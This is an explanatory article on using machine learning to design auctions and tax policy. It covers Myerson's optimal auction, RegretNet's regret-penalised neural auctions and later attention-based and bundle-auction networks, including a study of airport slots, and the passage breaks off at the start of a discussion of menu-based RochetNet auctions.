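# Machine learning used to design auctions and economic policies

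## The problem of choosing rules for people with private information

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. A seller who auctions a painting does not know what each bidder would pay for it. A government that sets an income tax does not know how much each worker could earn. Both must announce a rule before people respond in their own interest, and the result depends on both the rule and the responses. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, call this by its usual nickname, "inverse game theory", because a game theorist works out how people will play a given game, while a mechanism designer starts from the result she wants and looks for a game that produces it.

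A mechanism is any rule that determines outcomes and payments from what participants report or do, so an auction and a tax schedule are both mechanisms. For decades economists derived these rules by hand. Since 2017 computer scientists have also trained neural networks to find auction rules, and other researchers have used reinforcement learning to set taxes in simulated economies. The reason for using machine learning is clearest in auctions, where theory completely solves the one-item case but leaves most cases with two or more items unsolved.

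### What the designer may choose, and what she must respect

Take n bidders and m items. Bidder i's value for item j, written vᵢⱼ, is the most she would pay for it. In the simplest setting, which economists call additive, her value for several items is the sum of her values for each. She submits a list of bids bᵢ, which may or may not match her values. The auction itself consists of two functions of everybody's bids b. The allocation rule xᵢⱼ(b) gives the probability that bidder i receives item j, and the payment rule pᵢ(b) gives what she pays. Her utility is the value of what she gets minus the payment:

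uᵢ(vᵢ; b) = Σⱼ xᵢⱼ(b)·vᵢⱼ − pᵢ(b)

An auction is truthful if no bidder can gain by misreporting, whatever the others bid. With b₋ᵢ standing for the other bidders' bids, the condition is

uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, b₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(vᵢ; bᵢ, b₋ᵢ) for every vᵢ, bᵢ and b₋ᵢ.

The technical name is dominant-strategy incentive compatible, or DSIC. Individual rationality is the further condition that an honest bidder never ends up worse off than by staying at home:

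uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, b₋ᵢ) ≥ 0 for every vᵢ and b₋ᵢ.

Within these limits, the designer wants to maximize expected revenue, the average of Σᵢ pᵢ. She takes this average over the value distribution, which is her assumption about how likely bidders are to hold each possible set of values.

Bayesian truthfulness, a weaker version, requires only that honesty be a bidder's best strategy on average when the other bidders are honest too. It relies on bidders sharing the designer's beliefs about one another. Dominant-strategy truthfulness doesn't require shared beliefs, and it holds even when rivals bid foolishly.

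Restricting the search to truthful auctions rules out no equilibrium outcomes, even though most real auctions are not truthful. This follows from the revelation principle: for any mechanism and any equilibrium of it, some mechanism with honest reporting gives the same outcomes. In a first-price auction, for example, the winner pays her own bid, so everyone bids below her value. If two bidders have values uniform on [0,1], each bids half her value in equilibrium. The seller could instead ask for their values, halve them and run the same auction on the halved numbers. Neither bidder would then have a reason to lie as long as the other is honest. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits the first version of the principle to Gibbard in 1973 and the most general one to Roger Myerson, who also pioneered its use in regulation and auctions.

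### One item: the Myerson auction

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The auction is truthful, meaning that a bidder can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to her. Her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays if she does. Overbidding can therefore change the outcome only by making her win at a price above her value, and underbidding only by making her lose when the price would have been below it.

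With two bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1], the seller receives the smaller of the two values, which averages 1/3. If the seller sets a reserve price of 1/2, no bid below it wins, and the winner pays the larger of 1/2 and the other bid.

- Both values lie below 1/2 (probability 1/4). The seller keeps the item and earns nothing.
- Exactly one lies above 1/2 (probability 1/2). She earns 1/2.
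- Both lie above 1/2 (probability 1/4). The smaller one now averages 2/3, and she earns that.

The total is 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12, 25% more than before. In *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*, Roughgarden (2016) uses this example to ask whether a different reserve or an entirely different format could raise more revenue. Myerson (1981) showed in *Optimal Auction Design* that neither could.

His argument begins by removing payments from the problem. A lecture at the University of Edinburgh (2025) states the needed fact in its dominant-strategy form: a one-item auction is truthful if and only if a bidder's chance of winning never falls as her bid rises, and her payment follows the formula

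pᵢ(b) = bᵢ·xᵢ(b) − ∫₀^bᵢ xᵢ(t, b₋ᵢ) dt.

The formula sets the payment for a bid of zero to zero. When the rule awards the item without a lottery, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. So the designer's choice of who wins also determines the prices.

The second step is to average that payment over the bidder's possible values. Let F(v) be the probability that her value is at most v, and f(v) the density. Manyari and Huang (2014), in lecture notes from a course on algorithmic game theory, write out the algebra, which amounts to swapping the order of a double integral. Her expected payment comes out as the average of φ(v)·x(v), where

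φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v).

Myerson's φ, the virtual value, is close in meaning to marginal revenue. Selling to a bidder with value v brings in v, but the seller must then charge every bidder with a higher value less, since they could pretend to have value v. The subtracted term is the revenue the seller loses by charging them less.

Expected revenue therefore equals the expected virtual value of the winner, so the seller should give the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keep it if all of them are negative. For the uniform distribution, F(v) = v and f(v) = 1, so φ(v) = 2v − 1. This is negative below 1/2, so the seller sets a reserve of 1/2. Above 1/2, the higher value has the higher virtual value, so the highest bidder wins and pays the lowest bid that would have won, which is the larger of the other bid and 1/2. The larger of two uniform values has density 2v, so the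 revenue can also be checked by integrating (2v − 1)·2v from 1/2 to 1, which gives 5/12.

In Myerson's auction, the best reserve price does not depend on the number of bidders. The seller sometimes keeps an item that she does not value but a bidder does, here one time in four. If the bidders differ, the one with the higher value may lose. Suppose one bidder's value is uniform on [0,100] and another's is uniform on [0,200]. Their virtual values are 2v − 100 and 2v − 200, so the first bidder with a value of 80 beats the second with a value of 120. Handicapping the stronger bidder stops her from hiding how much she would pay. If the virtual value does not rise steadily with the value, Myerson flattens it where necessary and the same method works.

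All of this requires the seller to know the value distribution, and Myerson himself warned of "garbage-in, garbage-out". A wrong guess can reduce revenue, but the auction stays truthful and individually rational however wrong the distribution is, because the density f does not appear in the payment formula. If the two bidders' values are really uniform on [0, 0.6], the reserve of 1/2 earns about 0.15 on average, while no reserve would have earned 0.20. Roughgarden also cites a theorem of Bulow and Klemperer that limits how much knowing the distribution can be worth. If the virtual value never falls as the value rises, a plain second-price auction with one extra bidder earns at least as much as the optimal auction without her. For values uniform on [0, 1], three bidders and no reserve yield 1/2 on average, while two bidders and the optimal reserve yield 5/12.

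Still, the theory has raised revenue in practice. Roughgarden describes a 2008 field experiment at Yahoo in which Ostrovsky and Schwarz used past bids to fit a value distribution for each of about half a million search keywords. Yahoo had been charging the same ten-cent reserve on all of them. It moved each reserve halfway to its computed optimum, and auction revenue rose by several percent. Because Yahoo's auction was not truthful, the researchers had to infer values from bids by assuming that advertisers were playing a particular equilibrium, so the fitted distributions depended on that assumption.

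### Two items

Running Myerson's auction separately for each item can fail to maximize revenue, even with a single bidder. Suppose her values for two items are independent and uniform on [0,1]. Selling the items separately at 1/2 each yields expected revenue of 1/4 per item, or 1/2 in total. Selling them only as a pair at a price of about 0.82 yields 0.54, because the sum of two values varies less, relative to its size, than either value alone and is easier to price.

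Bundling doesn't always earn the most either. In *On Solutions for the Maximum Revenue Multi-item Auction*, Yao (2016) works out the case of two items and two or more bidders, where each value is independently one of two numbers, with the same probabilities for every bidder and item. Take two bidders and values of 1 or 2, equally likely. Selling each item separately earns 3 on average, and selling the pair as one lot earns 2.8125. The best truthful auction earns 3.125. In that auction, a bidder whose rival values both items at 1 can buy only the pair, for 3. Otherwise, each item is for sale at 2.

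The extra eighth is the net effect of two changes in what bidders pay. Against a weak rival, a bidder with values (2,1) now buys both items for 3 instead of one for 2, which adds 1 to revenue in a quarter of all cases. A bidder with values (2,2) pays 3 instead of 4, which lowers revenue by 1 in an eighth of all cases. The seller therefore bundles the items when competition is weak and unbundles them when it is strong. Few people would have guessed this rule, and it is optimal only for a range of numbers. If the higher value were 3 or more, selling the items separately would be best. Below 2 the optimal rule changes form, and below 5/3 it changes again.

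Auctions for several items are harder to design because bidders can't be ranked from low to high. With one item, each bidder has a single value, and a rule can be made truthful as long as her chance of winning never falls as that value rises. With two items, she can overstate one value while understating the other, so no single direction counts as "higher". An and Du give the condition that replaces the simple one, called cyclic monotonicity. It requires that, for every loop of possible bidders, giving each bidder the next one's allocation does not raise their total value. They add that optimal rules can need very long price lists and carefully tuned lotteries.

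Yao's example also shows that the seller's revenue can depend on which of the two notions of truthfulness is used. The Bayesian version earns the seller 3.1875, exactly 2% more than the other version, whereas it would earn nothing extra with one item and independent values.

Few exact solutions are known. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) lists those found in the 45 years since Myerson's paper. Several groups have solved variants of the one-bidder problem for particular distributions. With several bidders, there are solutions only for very limited settings, chiefly Yao's two-valued one. Nobody has a formula for the optimal auction with two bidders and two items when values are uniform on [0,1].

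### Letting a computer search

If nobody can derive the rule, a computer may be able to find it. Myerson noticed in 1981 that when each bidder has finitely many possible values, auction design is a linear programme. The designer maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and standard software can find the true optimum. He solved a small example in which two bidders each value an item at 10 or 100, and their values are correlated. The optimal auction gives the seller the item's full value, 70 on average. It does this partly by charging a low bidder 30 without giving them the item when the other bid is high, and by paying the bidders a total of 20 when both bids are low. Honest bidding is an equilibrium, but so is both bidders always claiming to have the low value, in which case the seller gives the item away and also pays them 20. Myerson adds that changing the payments can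 remove this bad equilibrium, but nothing in the linear programme requires that change.

In *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm proposed systematically using a computer to design a new mechanism for each situation. The input is a list of participants, their possible preferences with probabilities, and an objective. The output is the best rule that nobody can manipulate. They studied settings without payments, such as voting, and found that the problem is NP-complete even with two participants if the rule must pick one definite outcome for each set of reports. This means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. But allowing the rule to randomise turns the problem into a linear programme, because the unknowns become probabilities, which can take any value between 0 and 1.

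Jiang and colleagues write the programme for revenue as follows, where a profile is the set of every bidder's value for every item.

- The unknowns are the allocation probabilities xᵢⱼ and the payments pᵢ, separately for every profile.
- The objective is the sum of all payments, each weighted by the probability of its profile.
- One inequality per profile, bidder and possible lie states that the lie does not pay. A made-up report meaning "I stay out" counts as one of the lies, which takes care of individual rationality.
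- One inequality per profile and item keeps the seller from allocating more than she has.

Its size is the trouble. With k possible values per item, one bidder can have kᵐ different sets of values, and n bidders together make k^(nm) profiles. Each profile needs nm + n unknowns, and each bidder in each profile has kᵐ lies to rule out. For two bidders and five possible values per item the count runs:

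| Items | Profiles | Unknowns | Inequalities against lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 100 | 250 |
| 2 | 625 | 3,750 | 31,250 |
| 3 | 15,625 | 125,000 | 3,906,250 |
| 4 | 390,625 | 3,906,250 | 488,281,250 |

Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019) ran the three-item case in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, and it took 69 hours. With five possible values per item, five bidders and ten items would make 5⁵⁰ profiles, or about 9 × 10³⁴. Even that grid is coarse, and a rule that is truthful on it may not be truthful for values between its points.

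### Functions in place of tables

The linear programme is a table with an entry for every profile. Dütting and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network, a function that turns bids into allocation probabilities and payments through layers of simple arithmetic with many adjustable parameters. The number of parameters no longer has to grow with the number of profiles. Researchers call this approach differentiable economics because it uses derivatives to set the parameters.

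That method is gradient descent. The computer draws a batch of value profiles from the value distribution, calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter a score (here, negative average revenue), and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the score. It repeats this many thousands of times. Unlike solving a linear programme, gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best rule. The score described so far also does nothing to discourage rules that reward lying, so RegretNet, the system that Dütting and colleagues built, adds a penalty for such rules.

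Taxation, like an auction, is what economists call a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a rule and followers respond to it. The government announces a schedule of tax rates, and workers, who alone know what they could earn, decide how much to work and what to report. The leader can judge a rule only by the behaviour it will provoke. The designer of a truthful auction knows that behaviour in advance, because honest bidding is each bidder's best response. But a tax authority that raises a rate has to predict how much less people will work, either from a summary number such as the elasticity of income, which enters the economist Emmanuel Saez's tax formula, or by simulating the workers.

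Reinforcement learning suits the second route. A program tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make the actions that led to high rewards more likely. It does not need a formula linking the reward to its actions, so it can learn in a simulation too complex to differentiate. In the AI Economist, the best-known system of this kind, simulated workers use this method to learn how to respond to a tax, while a simulated government uses it to learn which tax to set.

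## RegretNet and the penalty on the gain from lying

If training rewarded revenue alone, it would produce an auction that charges every bidder her whole bid. With one bidder whose value is uniform on [0,1], that rule earns 1/2 on average if she bids honestly, twice what the best truthful auction earns. But she would instead bid and pay next to nothing. RegretNet's training therefore searches for each bidder's most profitable lie and penalizes the auction for the profit from that lie. Dütting and colleagues put the first version of the paper online in June 2017 and published the journal version in 2024.

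### From bids to probabilities and payments

RegretNet feeds all the bids at once, n × m numbers for n bidders and m items, to two separate networks. Each network passes the bids through a few layers of nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a smooth nonlinear function to the result. Training adjusts the weights. Dütting and colleagues found that two layers of 100 nodes were enough for the smaller auctions.

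The allocation network decides who gets what. For each item it produces a score for every bidder, plus one for a dummy bidder who stands for the seller keeping the item. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

xᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖⱼ), where k runs over the n bidders and the dummy.

With two bidders, scores of 2 and 1 and a dummy score of 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always add to one, so the auction can't hand out more of an item than exists. They change smoothly with the scores, which gradient descent requires.

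The payment network produces one number per bidder, p̃ᵢ, and squeezes it between 0 and 1. The bidder pays that fraction of the value she reported for what she expects to receive:

pᵢ = p̃ᵢ · Σⱼ xᵢⱼ·bᵢⱼ

An honest bidder's expected utility is then (1 − p̃ᵢ) times the value she expects to receive, which can't be negative, so the auction is individually rational whatever the network's weights are, even before training. The seller can also avoid charging bidders for items they don't win by charging p̃ᵢ·bᵢⱼ only for each item j that bidder i wins, which comes to the same amount on average.

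Truthfulness is harder to build in. Some designs guarantee it by allowing only rules that are truthful whatever the network's weights, but this may exclude the best auction when there are several bidders and several items. Dütting and colleagues instead let the two networks represent nearly any rule and penalised untruthful ones.

### Measuring the gain from a lie

Their measure is ex post regret, the most that bidder i could have gained by misreporting when everyone else's bids are v₋ᵢ:

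rgtᵢ(v) = max over b′ of [ uᵢ(vᵢ; b′, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ]

Expected ex post regret is the average of this quantity over value profiles drawn from the value distribution. The definition assumes that the liar sees the other bids before choosing her own. If the average is zero, no bidder can gain by lying, except perhaps in cases of probability zero. *ProportionNet* (2020), which builds on RegretNet, describes the method as relaxing truthfulness to this slightly weaker condition.

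A small positive expected regret is harder to interpret. A value of 0.001 could mean that every bidder can gain 0.001 by lying, or that one bidder in a hundred can gain 0.1 and the rest nothing.

### An example with one bidder

Suppose one bidder's value for an item is uniform on [0,1]. The seller sells her the item for 0.5b + 0.25 if her bid b is at least 0.5. A bid of 0.5 costs her 0.5, and a bid of 1 costs her 0.75, so an honest bidder never pays more than her value.

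If she bids honestly, average revenue is the integral of 0.5v + 0.25 from 0.5 to 1, which is 0.3125. The best truthful auction, a fixed price of 0.5, earns only 0.25. But a bidder with any value above 0.5 does best to bid exactly 0.5, because she still gets the item and saves 0.5v − 0.25. The expected regret is this saving averaged over all values, including those below 0.5, where lying gains her nothing, and it equals 0.0625. If she tells the best lie, the seller receives 0.5 half of the time, or 0.25 on average.

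The rule therefore appears to beat the optimum by 25%, but a sensible bidder would not pay any of the excess. The revenue figure for any auction with some remaining regret may be overstated in the same way, because it is calculated as if bidders were honest.

In this example, the lost revenue equals the regret because the lie changes only the price. In general, the seller loses the bidder's gain plus any fall in the value of what the bidder receives. If a bidder can gain a hundredth by pretending to want one item instead of two, the seller may lose the whole price of the second item. Reported revenue can therefore be much too high even when regret is small.

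### The training loop

Training minimises a single score, which engineers call an augmented Lagrangian:

C(w; λ) = −(average revenue) + Σᵢ λᵢ·rgtᵢ + (ρ/2)·(Σᵢ rgtᵢ)²

Here w is the set of weights in both networks, and rgtᵢ is bidder i's average regret on the training profiles. Each λᵢ is a penalty per unit of bidder i's regret, which starts low and rises as long as regret remains. The squared term adds a further penalty, scaled by ρ.

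The one-bidder example shows how the rising penalty works. The cut-off stays at 0.5, and the seller chooses how steeply the price climbs above it, charging 0.5 + s·(b − 0.5) with s between 0 and 1. The rule above has s = 0.5. Honest revenue is 0.25 + s/8 and expected regret is s/8, so each unit of regret adds exactly one unit of apparent revenue. Training starts with λ = 0 and ρ = 1. The score is lowest at s = 1, where the bidder pays her full bid and regret is 0.125. After each round λ rises by ρ times the regret, here 0.125. For eight rounds s = 1 remains the best choice. Then λ reaches 1, the linear penalty cancels the extra revenue, and the squared term pushes s to zero. The rule becomes a fixed price of 0.5, which is the true optimum.

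A very large penalty from the start would be simpler, but gradient descent can then get stuck near an auction that never sells anything, which has no regret and no revenue. Dütting and colleagues observed that their training runs focused on revenue in the early passes through the data and on regret later.

The remaining difficulty is the "max" in the definition of regret, since nobody has a formula for the best lie against a half-trained network. The program searches for it with a second round of gradient steps inside the first:

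1. Take a batch of 128 value profiles from a training sample of 640,000.
2. For every bidder in every profile, start from some false bid. Hold the networks fixed and adjust that bid 25 times, each time in the direction that raises her utility at her true values.
3. Compute the regret at the resulting lies, and change the networks' weights once so as to lower the score C.
4. After every 100 batches, raise each λᵢ by ρ times the current regret.

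The program stores the lies and improves them when the same profiles come up again. It makes up to 80 passes through the sample, or about 400,000 changes to the networks, and improves the lies 25 times before each change. Dütting and colleagues compare the search for lies to adversarial learning, in which one part of a program looks for inputs that make another part fail. Training can still miss the best auction because the score may have several separate low points.

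The final test is more thorough than the search during training. On 10,000 fresh profiles, the program starts from 1,000 random lies for each bidder, improves each one for 2,000 steps and keeps the most profitable. It uses many starting points because a search from just one can miss a profitable lie. In the example above, suppose the search for a bidder with value 1 starts from a bid of 0.3. She doesn't get the item at 0.3 or at slightly higher or lower bids, so the search has no direction to move in and finds no gain, even though a bid of 0.5 would have earned her 0.25 more than honesty. RegretNet's probabilities are smooth, so they seldom have perfectly flat stretches, but they can have nearly flat ones.

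Any gain from lying that the search finds is one a bidder could achieve, so the measured regret on a given set of profiles can be too low but not too high. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) lists this possible underestimate as one of RegretNet's two main limitations. In 2020, Curry and colleagues found a way to compute regret exactly. The other limitation is that some regret remains, which better measurement can't remove.

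### What the first experiments found

Dütting and colleagues began with cases that theorists had already solved, where they could compare a learned auction with the known optimum. All five cases have one bidder and two items. In the last two rows, the bidder has use for only one of the items.

| Bidder's values | Optimal revenue | RegretNet |
|---|---|---|
| Both uniform on [0,1] | 0.550 | 0.554 |
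| Uniform on [4,16] and on [4,7] | 9.781 | 9.734 |
| Drawn together from a triangle with corners (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) | 0.388 | 0.392 |
| Both uniform on [0,1], one item wanted | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Both uniform on [2,3], one item wanted | 2.137 | 2.137 |

Measured regret was below 0.001 in every case. Two of the learned auctions earn slightly more than the optimum, which no truthful auction can do, and Dütting and colleagues attribute this to the remaining regret. The first row exceeds the optimum by 0.004, at least four times the measured regret. This is possible because, as explained above, a lie can cost the seller more than it gains the bidder. The allocations provide further evidence of a match. When the researchers plotted which values led to which items, the regions closely followed those of the optimal auctions, although nothing in the training specified their shape.

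RegretNet was then tested on problems without known solutions. For two bidders and two items with all values uniform on [0,1], it earned 0.878. Sandholm and Likhodedov had searched two families of truthful rules in 2015, and the best auctions they found in each earned 0.860 and 0.862. In two further settings, a pair of items could be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. RegretNet earned 2.871 in the first, compared with 2.765 for the better of the two families, and 4.270 in the second, compared with 4.209.

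These comparisons are less secure than the first set, because an approximately truthful auction has an advantage over an exactly truthful one. Dütting and colleagues thought it "highly unlikely" that regret explained the lead over the older auctions, because the lead was about 2%, while regret had inflated revenue by 0.72% in the solved case. This inference from one auction to another is reasonable, but it is not a proof. A certified upper limit on what any truthful auction could earn would settle the question.

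For two bidders and three items, RegretNet took about 9 hours and the linear programme took 69. The linear programme's reported revenue was higher, at 1.53 against 1.291, but the researchers had to round each real value to the nearest point on its grid. After rounding, some honest bidders paid more than their items were worth to them, and the average regret was 0.019. RegretNet never overcharged an honest bidder, and its measured regret was below 0.001. A linear programme with a finer grid did not finish within a week.

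The largest auction Dütting and colleagues tried had five bidders and ten items, and training took less than 13 hours. The optimal auction at that size is unknown, so they compared RegretNet with two simpler auctions, one that runs Myerson's auction separately for each item and one that uses it to sell all ten items as a single lot. RegretNet earned more than both. Selling the items separately becomes optimal as the number of bidders grows without limit, so it is a strong benchmark, though it can still be improved on when there are only five bidders.

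### What the generalisation bound covers

A network could in principle do well on its training profiles by fitting their peculiarities. The paper therefore includes a generalisation bound, a theorem about how far results on a sample can differ from the true averages. Scale the bidders' values so that none exceeds 1, and draw L training profiles from the value distribution. With high probability, every network of a given size has expected revenue that is not much lower than its average on the sample, and expected regret that is not much higher. The main part of the permitted gap is proportional to a quantity Δ, which for additive bidders satisfies

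Δ ≤ O( √( R·(dₐ + dₚ)·log(L·W·max{K, mn}) / L ) ).

R is the number of hidden layers, K the number of nodes in each, dₐ and dₚ the numbers of weights in the two networks, and W a cap on the total size of those weights. The gap shrinks to zero as the sample grows. When bidders value bundles, the number of bundles doubles with each extra item, but the gap grows much more slowly because that number enters the formula only through a logarithm.

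The theorem holds for any network of this kind, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find a good one. It limits average regret but not the worst case. It also defines regret by the best possible lie, while the program calculates regret from the best lie it found. If the inner search misses a profitable lie on the training sample, the error carries over to the bound for the population. The theorem applies only if real bidders' values come from the same distribution as the training profiles.

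The bound is also loose at the sizes used in the experiments. With two bidders and two items, two networks that each have two layers of 100 nodes have about 22,000 weights in total. With L = 640,000 and W as low as 1, the square root is about 1.1, before multiplying by the constant omitted by the O notation. Since no value exceeds 1, a gap this large rules out almost nothing, while the measured regret was below 0.001. The formula shows how the need for data grows with the size of the auction and the networks, but the evidence that these particular auctions work on new profiles comes from the 10,000 test profiles.

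### Networks that fit the problem better

Most later work kept the regret penalty and changed the network. RegretNet takes the bids as one long list, so swapping two bidders' places in the list can change the outcome, even if nothing else distinguishes them. It also needs retraining whenever the number of bidders or items changes.

Rahme and colleagues designed EquivariantNet so that the order in which bidders and items are listed would not affect the auction's outcome. When bidders and items are interchangeable, at least one optimal auction treats them that way, so the search can exclude every rule that doesn't. Each layer of EquivariantNet combines each bid with the totals for its row, its column and the whole table, using the same weights throughout. Reordering the bidders therefore only reorders the results. Rahme and colleagues reported that EquivariantNet matched RegretNet's revenue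 but did not exceed it.

In *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022) introduced RegretFormer, which keeps the symmetry but replaces the layers with attention layers. In attention, the central operation in large language models, the network computes how much weight to give every other input when it processes each one. One attention layer compares each bid with the other bids for the same item, and another compares it with the same bidder's other bids. Because the network applies the same learned parameters to every bid, it can handle auctions of different sizes, including sizes absent from its training. In their experiments, RegretFormer consistently earned more revenue than RegretNet and EquivariantNet at the same level of regret.

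Making that comparison fair required a second change. In RegretNet, the designer influences the balance between revenue and regret only indirectly, through the starting values of λ and ρ and the speed at which they rise, and Rahme and colleagues had shown that a bad choice of these settings can ruin the result. Ivanov and colleagues instead let the designer set a regret budget as a percentage of revenue. The program raises the penalty on regret when regret is over budget and lowers it when regret is under. The budget starts loose and tightens, so that training does not settle early on an auction with little regret and little revenue. This let them train all three networks to the same budget and compare revenue directly.

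A network might appear to leave bidders little to gain from lying only because the search missed the most profitable lies. To check for this, "Optimal-er Auctions through Attention" took the best lies found against one network and tried them on another. RegretFormer kept its lead under this test. A regret budget makes the trade-off between revenue and regret explicit, but it limits only the regret that the search detects.

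CITransNet, a variant by Duan and colleagues that also uses attention, takes known features of the bidders and items as input, so the rule can depend on more than the bids. *ProportionNet* adds fairness to the aims of training, and researchers have similarly extended RegretNet to bidders with limited budgets. Rahme and colleagues also replaced the step-by-step search for lies with a second network that learns to produce them, which can make each round of training faster.

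### Bids on bundles

Assuming that bidders are additive is a simplification. An airline has little use for a landing slot without a take-off slot, so it values the pair far more than the two slots separately. If bidders can name a value for every bundle of m items, each submits 2ᵐ − 1 bids instead of m, which is 31 for five items and 1,023 for ten. Allocation also becomes more complicated, because each item belongs to many bundles but can be sold only once.

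Dütting and colleagues handled bundles by computing several sets of softmax probabilities, one for each bidder and one for each item, and taking the smallest that applied. They tested this with two items. Pham, Vaze and Chin (2025), in *Advancing Differentiable Economics*, extended this approach to more items by splitting the decision into two steps. The network first computes the probability that a bundle is available, which can't exceed the probability for the bundle's scarcest item. It then multiplies this by the probability that a particular bidder gets the bundle if it is available. They built two systems, CANet with ordinary layers and CAFormer with attention.

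They assumed that any table of probabilities that respects these limits describes a lottery over real allocations. Birkhoff proved this for single items, but it is false for bundles. Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) give a counterexample in *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* with three items a, b and c. If the bundles {a,b}, {b,c} and {a,c} are each sold with probability 1/2, each item is in use with total probability 1, so no item is oversold. But any two bundles share an item, so the seller can sell only one bundle at a time, and no lottery can produce these probabilities because they add up to more than 1. Their paper therefore adds a procedure that builds a real lottery as close as possible to the network's table and measures what is lost.

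Its new network, CAGraph, treats each combination of a bidder and a bundle as a point, and connects two points if they share a bidder or their bundles overlap, since both allocations can't then happen. Attention layers pass information along these connections. In the largest test with bundle values, which had two unequal bidders and five items, CAGraph earned 12.12 and the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction earned 6.99. VCG is truthful, gives the items to those who value them most, and charges each winner the value that the others lose because she takes part. It isn't designed to maximise revenue, so it is an easy benchmark to beat. The best truthful auction in the same comparison earned 11.14. CAGraph's lead over that auction is 9%, while the paper's summary gives its 73.5% lead over VCG.

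The result for the simplest case is more suspicious. With two additive bidders, two items and values uniform on [0,1], CAGraph earned 1.111 with a measured regret of 0.008, while RegretNet earned 0.878 and RegretFormer 0.908. No truthful auction can earn as much as CAGraph did. With one bidder's bids held fixed, the auction becomes a sale of two items to the other bidder alone, and a truthful sale of that kind earns at most 0.550 on average. The same limit applies to each bidder, so together they can pay at most 1.10 on average, even if the seller could give both items to both of them. Some of CAGraph's revenue must therefore come from bidders who bid truthfully even though they would gain by lying.

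Either those lies gain the bidders little and cost the seller a lot, or the search missed some lies. In their appendix, Pham and colleagues list error in the search among the possible causes of very high revenue. They also state that more starting points or steps could reveal larger gains.

### Airport slots

The 2026 paper applies CAGraph to take-off and landing slots at Washington National Airport, some of which have been auctioned before. In 2011 the US Department of Transportation made two airlines give up slots there and at LaGuardia, and JetBlue paid $40 million for eight pairs at Washington in a sealed-bid auction. In the paper's hypothetical auction, four carriers (JetBlue, Frontier, Spirit and Sun Country) bid for four slots between 08:00 and 22:00. They may bid on any two slots or on all four.

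Nobody has data on what such slots are worth to each carrier, so Pham and colleagues estimated it. For each carrier and bundle, a program uses records of fares, distances and seats to find the most profitable set of flights with equal numbers of arrivals and departures. It scales each flight's profit by a factor for the time of day. Pham and colleagues varied those factors randomly to produce 100,000 value profiles and used 80,000 of them for training. The dollar amounts are therefore modelled operating profits and are not comparable with the price JetBlue paid.

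CAGraph raises $391,000 on average when trained for revenue alone, compared with $139,000 for VCG, but the total value that carriers obtain from the slots falls from $819,000 to $418,000. When CAGraph is trained for a mix of revenue and value, with a weight of one quarter on revenue, it raises $370,000 and the slots yield $635,000 of value. Training for revenue alone instead of this mix therefore adds $21,000 of revenue but reduces value by $217,000, which is a poor bargain for a public authority.

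In the study, the designer can also set a target for fairness, measured by the Jain index of the carriers' net gains. The index is 1 when all four carriers gain equally and 1/4 when one of them gains everything. Raising the target from 0.25 to 0.875 reduces revenue by 4.3%. At the higher target, the carriers pay $379,054 for slots worth $379,313, which leaves $259 for the four of them to share. Pham and colleagues warn against maximising revenue without some protection for what bidders keep.

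An auction should not be able to take 99.9% of the winners' value when bidders have real private information. The result is probably due to how the study generates values. As the paper describes it, each profile has one set of time-of-day factors, which applies to all four carriers. Their values then rise and fall together, so the seller can infer nearly everything about one carrier's values from the other three carriers' bids. Myerson's example with correlated values showed that a seller in that position can take a buyer's full value without giving her a reason to lie. Real airlines also differ in costs and plans that a seller can't infer from their rivals' bids, so they would keep more of the gain.

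The slots can't be divided, so a lottery must turn the network's probabilities into a schedule. In a check on 20,000 test profiles with a separately trained network, the lottery reproduced the probabilities almost exactly every time. But revenue varies widely between draws, and in at least a quarter of them it is zero because no paying carrier wins. Drawing again until somebody wins raises the average to $536,000, but it also changes each carrier's chance of winning and therefore how much that carrier could gain by lying. Pham and colleagues measured regret only for the probabilities before the draw, so that gain is unknown.

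## Auctions that are truthful by construction

Bidders can still gain something by lying under RegretNet and its successors. Other researchers avoid this by training only menu-based rules, whose form ensures that bidders cannot gain by lying, whatever parameter values the training produces.

A menu is a list of bundles with prices. The seller writes a menu for each bidder without using her bid, then gives her the option that is best for her at the values she reports. She can't gain by lying, because an honest report already gets her the best option on the menu and a lie can't change the menu. The menu may depend on the other bids. In a second-price auction, for example, each bidder's menu lets her either get nothing and pay nothing or get the item at the highest rival bid.

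Menus can also describe every truthful auction, as the economist Peter Hammond showed in 1979. With the other bids fixed, a bidder's menu is the list of every bundle and payment she could get by making some bid. If the auction is truthful, bidding honestly gets her the best entry on that list. A search over menus therefore covers every truthful auction.

### RochetNet: a menu for one bidder

Dütting and colleagues introduced RochetNet in the same paper as RegretNet. It learns a menu for a single bidder. Option k gives her item j with probability αₖⱼ and costs βₖ, so her utility under the best option is

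u(v) = max over k of [ Σⱼ αₖⱼ·vⱼ − βₖ ].

One option always gives nothing and costs nothing, so an honest bidder's utility is never negative. Each expression in brackets is a linear function of her values, shifted down by the price, and u is the highest of these functions at each point. With one item, the graph of u is a chain of straight segments that get steeper from left to right, and the slope of each segment is the probability of getting the item. Jean-Charles Rochet proved in 1987 that a rule for one bidder is truthful exactly when her utility is a convex function of her values, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. The maximum of enough linear functions can approximate any convex function as closely as desired, so a large enough menu can do the same for the best auction.

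Suppose the seller has two items and offers the four options below.

| Option | Price | Utility at values (0.8, 0.5) | Utility at values (0.8, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
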